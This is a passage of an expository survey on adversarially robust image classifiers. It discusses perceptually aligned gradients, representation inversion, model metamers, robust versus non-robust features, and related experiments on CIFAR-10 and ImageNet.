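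Nobody can write down p(x) for photographs, but a diffusion model gives an estimate. If D(x, σ) is the model's estimate of x with noise of standard deviation σ removed, the gradient of the log-density of noisy images is approximately (D(x, σ) − x)/σ². The gradient's entry for a pixel is negative if the model would darken that pixel.

Srinivas and colleagues explain the resemblance through the data manifold, a curved surface on which natural images are assumed to lie and which has far fewer dimensions than pixel space. Turning an animal's head moves an image along the surface, while adding static moves it off. Suppose natural images have only two pixels and the second is always zero. If a classifier's gradient is (3, 4), the component pointing off the manifold contributes 16/25, or 64%, of the gradient's squared length. Reducing the 4 to 0.5 changes no prediction on a natural image but lowers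 this share to under 3%.

Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for very small random noise, the fraction of the squared gradient norm that lies off the manifold equals the fraction of the output's mean squared change that comes from off-manifold noise. So if off-manifold noise causes little of the change in a network's output, the network's gradient must lie mostly along the manifold.

The classification loss distinguishes between the two kinds of direction, although adversarial training does not. A network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell natural images apart. Off-manifold sensitivity helps much less with this and gives the adversary more to exploit, so training can remove it with little increase in that loss. For a linear model with a penalty on ‖w‖₂², the argument is exact, because any part of w perpendicular to all the training images adds to the penalty without changing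 a prediction on them. The best w therefore has no such part. For deep networks, Srinivas and colleagues rely on experiments and have no proof.

They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, with Gaussian noise and with l2 adversarial training, each at many strengths. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, estimated 128 manifold directions at each image, out of 3,072 dimensions. They then measured how much random perturbations along and off the manifold changed each classifier's output. To measure alignment, they used LPIPS to compare the classifier's gradient with the diffusion estimate. All three methods produced the same sequence:

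- With weak robustness, networks are accurate but more sensitive off the manifold than along it, and their gradients look like noise.
- At intermediate strengths, off-manifold sensitivity drops below on-manifold sensitivity, which has hardly changed. Alignment peaks in this band.
- With excessive robustness, on-manifold sensitivity falls too. Accuracy drops steeply and the gradients become less aligned.

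On ImageNet, the gradients of the l2-trained networks from Salman and colleagues also became more aligned as robustness increased. Srinivas and colleagues again found that alignment later declined when they trained excessively robust networks on 64×64 ImageNet images. A larger ε therefore does not always make gradients more recognisable.

They call the intermediate regime "Bayes-aligned", after the Bayes optimal classifier, which knows the true probability of each class given the image. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of its log-probability for class y is

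$$\nabla_x \log p(y\mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x\mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

If the background is independent of the class, it contributes equally to both terms on the right and cancels. The ideal gradient therefore covers only the parts of the image that distinguish the classes. The experiments compared the gradients of robust networks with the gradient of a single log-density, which still includes the background, so they tested a looser resemblance than the theory predicts. Using LPIPS on gradients adds some uncertainty because it is designed for comparing photographs.

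*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that try to reconstruct private training images from a classifier. Across the networks it tested, the gradients these attacks follow generally had more recognisable structure when the network was more robust. The paper again compared the gradients visually, after normalising their size.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compared the main directions of variation among the inputs that a network assigns to a class with those among natural images. The overlap was at chance level for standard networks and only slightly higher for the most robust ones. This result and that of Srinivas and colleagues can both hold, because a network that is insensitive to off-manifold changes will still assign an image to the same class after it moves a long way off the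 manifold. The set of inputs assigned to that class will then include many unnatural images, even if the network's gradient at a natural image is well aligned.

### Which way the causation runs

Randomised smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over noisy copies of the image, can produce aligned gradients without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) showed this with an ImageNet ResNet-50 in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*. They used noise with σ = 0.5 and let a targeted attack move images up to an l2 distance of 40, or about 26/255 per value if spread evenly. The attacked images resembled the target class, while the same attack on a standard network only made the image grainy. With σ = 1, the attack tended to paint a single coherent object, and with σ = 0.25 it scattered features of the class across the image.

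The gradient of a smoothed network is the average of the gradients at noisy copies of the input. Kaur and colleagues estimated this average from 20 copies at a time. Averaging cancels whatever varies randomly between copies, so some of the improvement may come directly from smoothing. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports alignment in a third family, 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output cannot change by more than the distance the input moves. With a suitable loss, their gradients point towards the closest real example of another class. All three methods restrict how sharply the output can change, and this restriction may matter more than the use of attacks in training.

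Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the converse: whether training a network to have gradients that look like objects makes it robust. They trained on unperturbed images with an extra loss term that turns the gradient of each class score towards a chosen target direction. The term depends only on the cosine of the angle between the two, so it does not penalise the gradient's length. They explained in a workshop version that using a robust network's gradients as targets would be circular, because the new network would imitate the robust one's behaviour around each image. Their best targets came from a diffusion model, using the difference of log-density gradients in the formula above. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with all robust accuracies measured by AutoAttack.

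| Training | Clean accuracy | l2, 0.5 | l2, 1 | l∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient alignment | 78.56% | 55.39% | 30.43% | 23.97% |
| PGD, l2 radius 0.5 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 18.81% | 19.63% |
| PGD, l∞ radius 8/255 | 82.49% | 56.57% | 25.26% | 37.59% |

Training networks for gradient alignment gave them most of the l2 robustness of adversarial training without using an attack during training. They were more robust than l2 adversarially trained networks to attacks of twice the usual radius, but their clean accuracy was eight points lower. One would also expect this pattern from adversarial training at a larger radius. Increasing the weight of the alignment term made networks more aligned and more robust. However, the adversarially trained baselines may be weak, since the l∞ one is about nine points less robust than the ResNet-18 that Wang and colleagues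 started from on the same task.

The experiment shows that changing the gradient's direction can cause robustness, but not that the direction has to be meaningful to people. Ganz and colleagues also tried a cruder target, the direction from each training image towards one arbitrary image of the class. This still gave 46.63% robust accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5. If a class score's gradient pointed towards a fixed image r everywhere, the score would depend only on the distance to r, which would make it a very smooth function. The robustness may come from this smoothness. Training towards a fixed random pattern for each class would help show whether smoothness or meaningful directions cause the robustness.

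Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used an even simpler target. Starting from a standard Swin Transformer, they trained the class-score gradients to concentrate on the edges of the input image. The network reached 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% robust accuracy at an l∞ radius of 4/255, about 62% of the robust accuracy from PGD training. They concluded that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. But the target is the same for every class, so it contains no information about what a dog or a cat looks like. The finding supports a narrower claim, that a network becomes more robust when it depends on edges instead of flat regions.

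Their results also show that alignment is a poor measure of robustness. The edge-trained network's class-score gradients followed edges more closely than the PGD-trained network's (a correlation of 0.61 against 0.56), but its robust accuracy was 21 points lower. In 2020, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues had already found that networks trained at small radii could have aligned gradients but little resistance to attacks. The excessively robust networks of Srinivas and colleagues were less sensitive to perturbations, but their gradients were also less aligned.

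The evidence fits a common cause of robustness and object-like gradients better than it fits one causing the other. Removing a network's sensitivity to fine, noise-like patterns makes attacks harder and leaves a cleaner gradient. Training against attacks, averaging over noise and controlling the gradient directly can all remove this sensitivity. The gradient then becomes recognisable well before the network is robust at a large radius.

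### Whether an aligned gradient explains the decision

A gradient is a faithful explanation if it marks the pixels that the network's prediction depends on, whether or not it looks meaningful. A standard network's noisy gradient is locally faithful, because a small step along it often changes the prediction. It looks meaningless because the network is sensitive to patterns that mean nothing to people.

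A picture can also look convincing while carrying little information about the network. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones and found that some popular explanation methods, though not the plain gradient, produced nearly the same pictures as before. They compared these methods to edge detectors, which outline the objects in an image without using a classifier. So the resemblance between a robust gradient and the image's edges can't establish that the gradient is faithful to the network.

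Class-score gradients have a further problem, which Srinivas and Fleuret described in 2021. A network turns its class scores f₁, f₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Adding the same function g(x) to every class score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. But the gradient of every class score changes by ∇g(x), which can be any picture. Two networks that assign identical probabilities to every image can therefore have completely different class-score gradients. Their loss gradients are still the same, because the loss depends only on the probabilities.

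This affects some of the evidence on alignment. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju added up the gradients of all the class scores. This sum is proportional to the gradient of the average score, and shifting the average score alone doesn't change the probabilities. They got similar results with the gradient of the predicted class, but that gradient also includes the part shared by all classes. The edge-trained network may be another case, since the correlation between its gradients and edges was 0.61 for class scores but only 0.39 for the loss. Tsipras and colleagues and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues both found alignment in the loss gradient of adversarially trained networks, so alignment in those networks is not an artefact of this kind.

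In most direct tests, the gradients of robust networks are more faithful than those of standard networks. Srinivas and colleagues made images that contained an MNIST digit and, above or below it, the letter A, which was the same for every class. They added noise to either the digit or the letter and measured how much a ResNet-18's output changed. The standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and this difference was much greater in the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network's gradients were also perceptually aligned, so in this case the network with clean-looking gradients was also insensitive to the irrelevant part of the image. The task is very simple, though, and few photographs divide so clearly into signal and background.

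Shah, Jain and Netrapalli ran a broader test in 2021. They kept only the pixels where a network's gradient was largest, or only those where it was smallest, and trained new networks on each set of masked images. The large-gradient pixels were more useful for classification than the small-gradient ones when the original network was robust, but often no more useful when it was standard. The test shows which pixels carry information about the class, but not necessarily which ones the original network used, because a new network could learn from pixels that the original ignored.

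Etmann and colleagues' measurements suggest another reason to trust a robust network's gradient more. They compared the score gap between the top class and its closest rival with the part of the gap that comes from multiplying the image by the gradient. On ImageNet, the median size of this part rose from about 40% of the median gap in the least robust network to almost 100% in the most robust one. On MNIST, the percentage fell to below half at high robustness, so the gradient does not always account for more of the gap in a more robust network.

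Even a faithful gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the input. Suppose a score rises with a pixel's brightness up to 0.5 and then stays flat. At a brightness of 0.8, the gradient for that pixel is zero, but blacking it out would lower the score. The gradient also describes only the network that produced it, so a robust network's clear gradient cannot explain a standard network's decisions on the same image. The standard network may have used features that adversarial training removes.

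## What can be recovered from a robust representation?

Representation inversion searches for an image whose representation matches that of a given image. It gives a broader view of a network than an input gradient does. A ResNet-50 reduces a 224×224 colour image from 150,528 values to a representation of 2,048, so many images share each representation. The search finds one of them, and comparing it with the given image shows what kind of difference the network ignores.

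### Inverting a representation

Engstrom and colleagues start from a source image x₁ and change it until its representation is as close as possible to that of a target image x₂:

$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_{\delta}\ \|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

They ran 10,000 PGD steps of size 1 within an l2 radius of 1,000. With pixel values from 0 to 1, no two images of this size are more than 388 apart, so the radius did not limit the search. They also left out any term that favours natural-looking images, which many earlier methods had included. Such a term improves the pictures but makes it hard to tell how much of a picture comes from the network.

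With a standard ResNet-50, the search ends at an image that has nearly the target's representation but still looks like the source. With a ResNet-50 trained at ε = 3, it ends at an image that resembles the target, though not in every detail. This happens whether the search starts from random noise or from any photograph. Most of these experiments used Restricted ImageNet, so the network had only learned to sort pictures into nine groups of animals. Its representations still yielded recognisable versions of pictures from other ImageNet classes, so they contain much more information than is needed to assign the nine labels.

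A two-pixel example shows why standard and robust networks differ. Suppose pixel p shows the object and pixel q shows faint noise, with the source image at (0, 0) and the target at (1, 0.1). If a standard network's representation is p + 10q, the target's representation is 2. Gradient descent from the source moves in the direction (1, 10) and matches it at about (0.02, 0.20), where the object pixel is still almost black. If a robust network's representation is just p, the search ends at (1, 0), which recovers the object and loses only the noise.

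The evidence for these inversions is a set of pictures. Engstrom and colleagues chose the images at random, so these are not hand-picked examples, and they found similar results on the full ImageNet. But they did not score the resemblance or have independent viewers judge it. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, show the same contrast for two other network architectures, again in pictures.

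### How far the search has to go

Engstrom and colleagues measured how far an image must move before its representation matches the target's. They confined δ to an l2 ball around the source and recorded the smallest distance to the target's representation that PGD could reach, as a fraction of the length of the target's representation. The standard network's representation came close to the target's after a small change to the image, while the robust network's came close only when the ball was much larger than the training radius of 3.

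The training objective penalises wrong answers within a distance of 3 from each training image but places no direct condition on the representation. A network could satisfy it by being insensitive inside those balls and as sensitive as a standard network outside them. PGD could then match the target's representation just outside the ball around the source image. It found no such match, which suggests that training at a small radius had made the network less sensitive over a much larger region.

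A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, since PGD can miss a solution that exists. But the pictures from this test give some further support, because even in small balls, where the match was poor, the altered source showed recognisable features of the target.

### Single features and mixtures of images

The same approach can show what a single coordinate of the representation responds to. Feature visualisation starts from an image x₀ and looks for the change that makes coordinate i as large as possible:

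$$x' = x_0 + \arg\max_{\delta}\ R(x_0+\delta)_i$$

Engstrom and colleagues used 200 optimisation steps of size 1, with no penalty or post-processing. For the standard network, the result usually looked like the starting image or an abstract pattern. For the robust network, each coordinate produced a recognisable feature that stayed the same across different starting images, including noise. The test photographs that activated a coordinate most strongly also contained its feature, so the feature was not just a by-product of the optimisation.

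Researchers can get better-looking pictures from standard networks by, for example, jittering and rotating the image during the search. Engstrom and colleagues tried this with VGG-16, an older design that tends to give good visualisations. Judging only by eye, they found the results still much harder to read than the robust network's.

Stopping the search as soon as the chosen coordinate exceeds all the others adds a feature to a photograph without erasing what is already there. This method added stripes or red limbs to animals, and the reported results include randomly chosen coordinates as well as hand-picked ones.

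They also used inversion to blend two images. For a number λ between 0 and 1, they searched for an image whose representation is close to λR(x₁) + (1 − λ)R(x₂). The search started from an average of the two images' pixels, which looks like a double exposure with both objects faintly visible. The standard network's blends still looked much like this starting image. In the robust network's blends, the features of one image changed gradually into those of the other.

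### Making images with a classifier

One can also run the search on a class score, which turns a classifier into an image generator. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) drew a random starting image from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of the desired class. They then lowered the loss for that class with 60 PGD steps, within an l2 radius of 40 for ImageNet. The ImageNet classifier, trained at ε = 3, was only 45% accurate, yet it produced recognisable pictures of many of the 1,000 classes, partly because the starting images already had the typical colours and rough layout of their class.

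Santurkar and colleagues scored the pictures with the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier is confident about each picture and the pictures cover many classes. FID compares the statistics of a network's features on generated and real images, and lower is better. BigGAN was a leading image generator at the time.

| Images | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, ImageNet | FID, ImageNet |
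|---|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 11.2 | 331.9 | – |
| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 | 36.0 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier beats BigGAN on Inception Score but does much worse on FID. Santurkar and colleagues explain that the classifier's pictures are in effect adversarial examples. Because adversarial examples often carry over between networks, the pictures also make the scoring classifier confident, which raises the Inception Score. FID is therefore the more informative measure here, and by that measure the pictures are still easy to distinguish statistically from photographs. The comparison is also inexact because BigGAN's images were slightly larger, and its Inception Score drops to 166.5 at a lower resolution.

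The same classifier can repair and sharpen images. To fill in a missing patch, the search raises the score of the correct class while a penalty keeps the rest of the picture unchanged. Some failures were plausible pictures that differed from the original, and others were plainly wrong. To enlarge a picture eightfold, the search starts from a blocky enlargement and stays close to it. This gave a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy in decibels) of 21.53, compared with 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, a standard resizing method. The difference is statistically reliable but amounts to only about 5% less squared error.

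The images the search produces depend on what the classifier has learned. Santurkar and colleagues trained l2-robust networks to tell horses from zebras and could then add or remove stripes. An l∞-robust network trained on the same pictures appeared to associate horses with blue sky, and its translations failed. The exact radius seemed to matter less. On CIFAR-10, a network trained at ε = 1 gave almost the same results as one trained at ε = 0.5.

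Later methods combined robust classifiers with other tools. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used a robust classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model towards a chosen class. *MAGIC* (2022) generated images by inverting a classifier that was trained at a small radius and remained highly accurate on ordinary images.

### Networks trained to invert

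Searching for each image separately is slow and recovers only one of the many images that fit a representation. Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, instead trained a generator network to turn representations directly into images. They used the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a 6×6 grid with 256 values at each position. This layer is earlier than the one Engstrom and colleagues inverted. The generator had the same design for the standard and robust AlexNets, so differences in the results should come from the representations.

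PSNR, LPIPS and SSIM compare the reconstructions with the originals. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. With a generator trained only to match pixels, PSNR was 17.56 for the standard AlexNet and 19.90 for the robust one. When the generator was also trained to match features and to fool a network trained to detect generated images, the robust model had higher PSNR (17.23, compared with 15.06) and SSIM (0.358, compared with 0.307), but slightly worse LPIPS (0.567, compared with 0.547).

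Even the better reconstructions are rough. A PSNR of 17.23 corresponds to a typical error of about 14% of the brightness range, and 15.06 to about 18%. Still, the standard network's representation clearly retains a good deal of information about the image. A trained generator can extract some of it, while the plain search used by Engstrom and colleagues ends at an image that resembles the source image.

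Rojas-Gomez and colleagues also ran that search on the robust AlexNet. The search reached a PSNR of 16.72, higher than the trained generator achieved with the standard network, but its SSIM was only 0.181. The generator was trained on many photographs, so it can fill in details that the representation has lost. This makes its pictures better reconstructions but less direct evidence of what the representation contains.

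To see how the radius matters, they trained an AlexNet at each of five l2 radii and a generator for each:

| ε | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.12 | 0.20 | 0.657 |
| 0.5 | 14.41 | 0.26 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 15.50 | 0.30 | 0.614 |
| 3 | 15.53 | 0.26 | 0.629 |
| 4 | 15.61 | 0.25 | 0.644 |

(The paper's text divides these radii by 255, but this is probably a slip. The attack's steps had a length of 0.5, about forty times a radius of 3/255.)

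Nearly all the improvement occurs by ε = 2. Beyond that, PSNR barely rises and the other two measures get worse. Srinivas and colleagues found a similar pattern for gradients, which were most recognisable at intermediate radii. With only one network per radius, the small differences between ε = 2 and ε = 4 may be due to chance, but the gain over the standard network is clear.

The advantage was largest on images unlike those used in training. When Rojas-Gomez and colleagues enlarged ImageNet pictures tenfold before reconstructing them, PSNR was 23.96 with the robust AlexNet and 13.10 with the standard one. They found similar gains in pixel accuracy with VGG-16 and a wide ResNet, both trained against l∞ balls.

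### Metamers

If a robust network's representation captures what people see, then people should recognise a dog in any image that has the same representation as a photograph of a dog. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In perception research, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a given photograph at some stage of a network.

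Their procedure is essentially representation inversion with stricter checks. It starts from noise and takes 24,000 gradient steps to match the activations that a photograph produces. A metamer was used only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than those of randomly paired images match each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the photograph. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, chair or truck, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people identified 89% of ordinary photographs.

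For all ten standard networks tested, people's recognition of the metamers fell from stage to stage and ended near chance. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, although the networks confidently classified them as intended. Metamers from networks trained without labels were no easier to recognize, and neither were those from networks trained on images with altered textures to make them rely more on shape.

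Adversarial training made late-stage metamers significantly more recognisable in all five networks of the main comparison, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Feather and colleagues also tested whether smoother images explained the benefit. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search made a standard AlexNet's metamers easier to recognise, but not as easy as those of an adversarially trained AlexNet.

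So the pictures in Engstrom and colleagues' paper reflect a real effect, but they make the match with human vision look closer than it is. People still recognised the robust networks' late-stage metamers less often than photographs. Even those recognition rates overstate the match, because people chose among 16 categories and can often pick the right one from a badly distorted image. Feather and colleagues' test was harder in one respect, though, because their final stage is the list of class scores, which comes after the representation that Engstrom and colleagues inverted.

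More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 networks, robustness and metamer recognisability were correlated at 0.73, but mostly because adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, yet one had much more recognisable metamers than the other.

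This is less surprising given that adversarial robustness and metamers test opposite failures. Adversarial examples show that a network responds to changes people ignore, while unrecognisable metamers show that it ignores changes people notice. Training against small perturbations directly targets the first failure, but its objective does not rule out the second.

Like people, other networks usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers, but they did better with those of adversarially trained networks. Across all the networks and stages, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network is insensitive to some differences for reasons peculiar to that network, and that adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities.

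They found similar results for networks that recognise spoken words, though the benefit depended on the space in which the ball was defined. Perturbing the sound wave during training usually helped, but in one network an l2 radius of 1 gave no significant benefit. Perturbing the cochleagram, a representation of the sound modelled on the output of the inner ear, helped more. Pixel space may likewise not be the best choice for images.

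*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) followed up the finding about the peculiarities of individual networks. It confirmed that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, then matched one image to several networks by switching between them every few steps. These metamers could look natural and recognisable, for groups of standard networks as well as robust ones. This fits the idea that single-network metamers are unrecognisable largely because each network ignores differences that others detect. However, the paper measured recognisability by comparing classification outputs, not by asking people. *MAME* instead uses people's feedback to guide the search for metamers.

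### Small changes that shift human judgements

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) asked whether image changes that fool a robust network also affect people. They used ResNet-50s to alter photographs from Restricted ImageNet within l2 balls of different radii, then showed each result to online participants for 0.2 seconds. The participants then chose one of the nine animal groups.

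Random noise with an l2 length of up to 30 hardly affected people's answers, and neither did changes of that length designed on a standard network. When the changes were designed on a network trained at ε = 3, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original animal. These changes could also steer people towards a chosen animal, which they picked 60% of the time at a length of 30, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the chosen animal, up to the same length, had almost no effect.

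Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a change of length 30 is less than a quarter of that distance, but it is ten times the training radius. Spread evenly, it would change every pixel value by about 20/255, which is easily visible. With the robust network, these relatively small changes added visible features of another animal, and people who had to pick one of nine answers often chose the one that matched the new features.

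Changes designed on a network trained with radius ε = 1 influenced people much less than changes designed on one trained at 3. Raising the radius to 10 brought no further benefit and made the changes slightly less efficient, since they needed a length of about 11, compared with 9 for the network trained at 3, to make more than 10% of participants choose the intended animal. Networks trained against l∞ balls were significantly worse at steering people than l2-trained ones, though Gaziv and colleagues do not say whether the two kinds were equally robust.

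People were still harder to mislead than the networks. No one can compute a human observer's gradients, so for a fair comparison Gaziv and colleagues tested the altered images on a second robust network, trained from a different random start. People needed changes about twice as large to make as many errors as this second network. Longer viewing did not explain the gap, since results were similar for exposures between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds. The true gap could be smaller if people have weaknesses that cannot be found using these networks.

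## Which features does adversarial training keep, and which does it remove?

In Tsipras and colleagues' artificial example, a standard classifier relies on many weak features that a robust classifier can't use, because an adversary can reverse them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas, Santurkar and others, extended this account to real images in 2019 and tested it with training sets built so that only some patterns were informative. Later research examined what the surviving features have in common and how networks store them.

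### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. "Furriness" could be a feature, and so could a faint texture that nobody notices. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is ρ-useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ \ge\ \rho > 0$$

It is γ-robustly useful if it still does so after the adversary has made it as misleading as possible on every image:

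$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma > 0$$

Here Δ is the set of allowed perturbations, such as an l2 ball. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its average in the second is negative. Standard training does not distinguish these features from robust ones, because both lower the loss on unaltered images.

For a linear feature with weights w, an l2 adversary lowers the feature's usefulness by ε‖w‖₂. Suppose a coarse feature has a usefulness of 0.9 and a weight norm of 0.5, while a faint one has a usefulness of 0.3 and a weight norm of 2. At ε = 0.5, the coarse feature keeps a usefulness of 0.65, but the faint one falls to −0.7 and points to the wrong label on average. Whether a feature is robust depends on the radius, so the faint feature would count as robust at ε = 0.1, where it keeps 0.1. It is robust only below a radius of 0.15,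 while the coarse feature is robust below 1.8.

### Training sets with one kind of feature

To isolate robust features, the researchers started from a CIFAR-10 network trained at an l2 radius of 0.5. For each training image, they picked another image at random and used representation inversion to alter it until the robust network represented both images the same way. They then gave the altered image the training image's label. The features that the robust network uses still predict this label, but all other features come from the randomly chosen image and should be uninformative.

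They trained new networks on these "robustified" images, with no attacks during training, and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. As a control, they built a second set of images the same way, but using a standard network.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at l2 radius 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | standard | 95% | 4% |
| Original | adversarial | 91% | 82% |
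| Robustified | standard | 85% | 48% |
| Control | standard | 88% | 1% |

Ordinary training on the robustified images produced a fairly robust network, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method. Networks with a different architecture from the one used to build the images gave similar results, so the images do more than encode one network's weights.

The next experiment isolated non-robust features. For each image, the researchers chose a target class, added a small perturbation that made a standard network predict that class, and changed the label to match. The training set looks mislabelled to a person, who might see a picture of a dog labelled "cat". Yet networks trained on it could classify unaltered, correctly labelled test images. With random target classes, their accuracy was 63% on CIFAR-10 and 88% on Restricted ImageNet.

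With random targets, the perturbation might also add a little visible evidence for the new label. The researchers therefore built another version of the training set, in which every image received the label of the next class in the list. A network that learned from the visible content of these images would get every test image wrong. The networks still reached 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64% on Restricted ImageNet, so they must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in real photographs of the target class.

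### Objections and replies

In a 2019 comment on the paper in the online journal *Distill*, Gabriel Goh measured how much robust information had leaked into the mislabelled images. He trained a linear classifier on them using only robust features. With random targets, it classified about 24% of real test images correctly, where guessing gives 10%. With the fixed shift of labels, it did no better than guessing, so the 44% from that version is the more trustworthy of the two CIFAR-10 figures.

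Goh also pointed out a gap in the definitions. Adding a sensitive but meaningless quantity to a robust feature gives a new feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though an attack doesn't change its useful part. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions allow this, but answer that their experiments rule it out as an explanation, because a network trained on changes to a meaningless quantity would learn nothing that helps on real images.

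Preetum Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples are "bugs", meaning that their perturbations fool a network without carrying any useful feature. He constructed such examples and labelled them with the class the attack targeted, and networks trained on them learned nothing that generalised. Ilyas et al. accepted this in their reply. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" claims that non-robust features exist and are enough to make networks vulnerable, which leaves room for other causes.

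Eric Wallace questioned what the mislabelled sets prove, because networks can learn from wrong labels even without perturbations. He collected the training images that a partly trained network got wrong, labelled them with its wrong answers, and trained a new network on these alone. It reached about 50% on the CIFAR-10 test set. The new network can learn from wrong labels because they still carry information about how the first network classifies images. In their reply, the researchers agreed that their own experiment also transfers knowledge between networks. They argued that it must transfer non-robust features, since only the small perturbation connects each image to its new label.

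*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), by Li, Wang and colleagues, challenges how far the two results extend. They found that robust features remained useful to networks that learn without labels, but non-robust features were of little use. They suggest that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to supervised training. They also found that networks trained normally on robustified images had little robustness against AutoAttack, so the 48% in the table is probably partly due to a weaker attack. The evidence that non-robust features are useful in supervised image classification still stands, but filtering the training data is not a substitute for adversarial training.

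### Feature purification

Adversarial training can also make a network robust by keeping a feature and cleaning it up. Allen-Zhu and Li argued in 2020 that this is mostly what it does, and called the process feature purification. They studied two-layer networks whose inputs each combine a few patterns from a large collection. Ordinary training gives a hidden unit a large weight on a useful pattern, but also tiny weights on very many others. They proved that, for data of this kind, adversarial training removes most of the tiny weights and keeps the large one.

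Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 on its main pattern and 0.02 on each of 10,000 others, all perpendicular to one another. A natural image that contains five of the others at full strength changes the unit's output by 0.1. An l2 perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over all 10,000, alters each pattern by 0.005 but changes the output by 1. Spending the same length on the main pattern would change the output by 0.5. Most of the change an adversary can cause therefore comes from the small weights, which hardly affect the output on ordinary images.

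Purification helps explain why single coordinates of a robust representation give such clear pictures. The proof covers only small networks and artificial data, but Allen-Zhu and Li supported the wider claim with experiments on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training could purify some features and remove others in the same network, since purification would leave nothing of a feature made entirely of faint patterns.

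### Shape, texture and spatial frequency

Standard ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture. Geirhos and colleagues showed this in 2019 using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Shown a cat with elephant skin, most people answer "cat", while standard networks usually answer "elephant". Zhang and Zhu found the same year that adversarially trained networks did better than standard ones on images with altered texture, but worse on images whose patches had been shuffled, which destroys the overall shape.

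In 2020, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen confirmed that robust versions of three ImageNet networks relied much more on shape than the standard versions did. But they also found that adversarial training had shifted many individual units away from objects and towards simpler patterns, such as colours and smooth textures. The preference for shape therefore seems to come from how the network combines its units.

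Spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness varies across an image, explains part of this. Outlines and broad areas of colour contain a lot of low-frequency content, while fine texture is mostly high-frequency. An l2 ball allows equally large perturbations at every frequency, because splitting an image into frequencies preserves Euclidean distances. But most of the contrast in natural images is at low frequencies, so a perturbation of fixed length is small compared with the low-frequency differences between images and can be much larger than the high-frequency ones.

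Huang and colleagues found that attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network exploited high frequencies less than attacks on a standard one did. Yin and colleagues reported in 2019 that adversarial training made networks more accurate on noisy and blurred images but less accurate on foggy or low-contrast ones. Fog and reduced contrast mainly affect the low frequencies that a robust network depends on.

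### Backgrounds and other spurious cues

A feature can be robust without being part of the object. Cows often stand on grass, for example, and a small perturbation can't easily erase a large green area. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) calls features that belong to the object "core" and those that accompany it "spurious". It shows that in a linear regression problem, adversarial training with l1 or l2 balls makes a model rely more on spurious features. With an l∞ ball, this happens only if the spurious features have a larger scale than the core ones.

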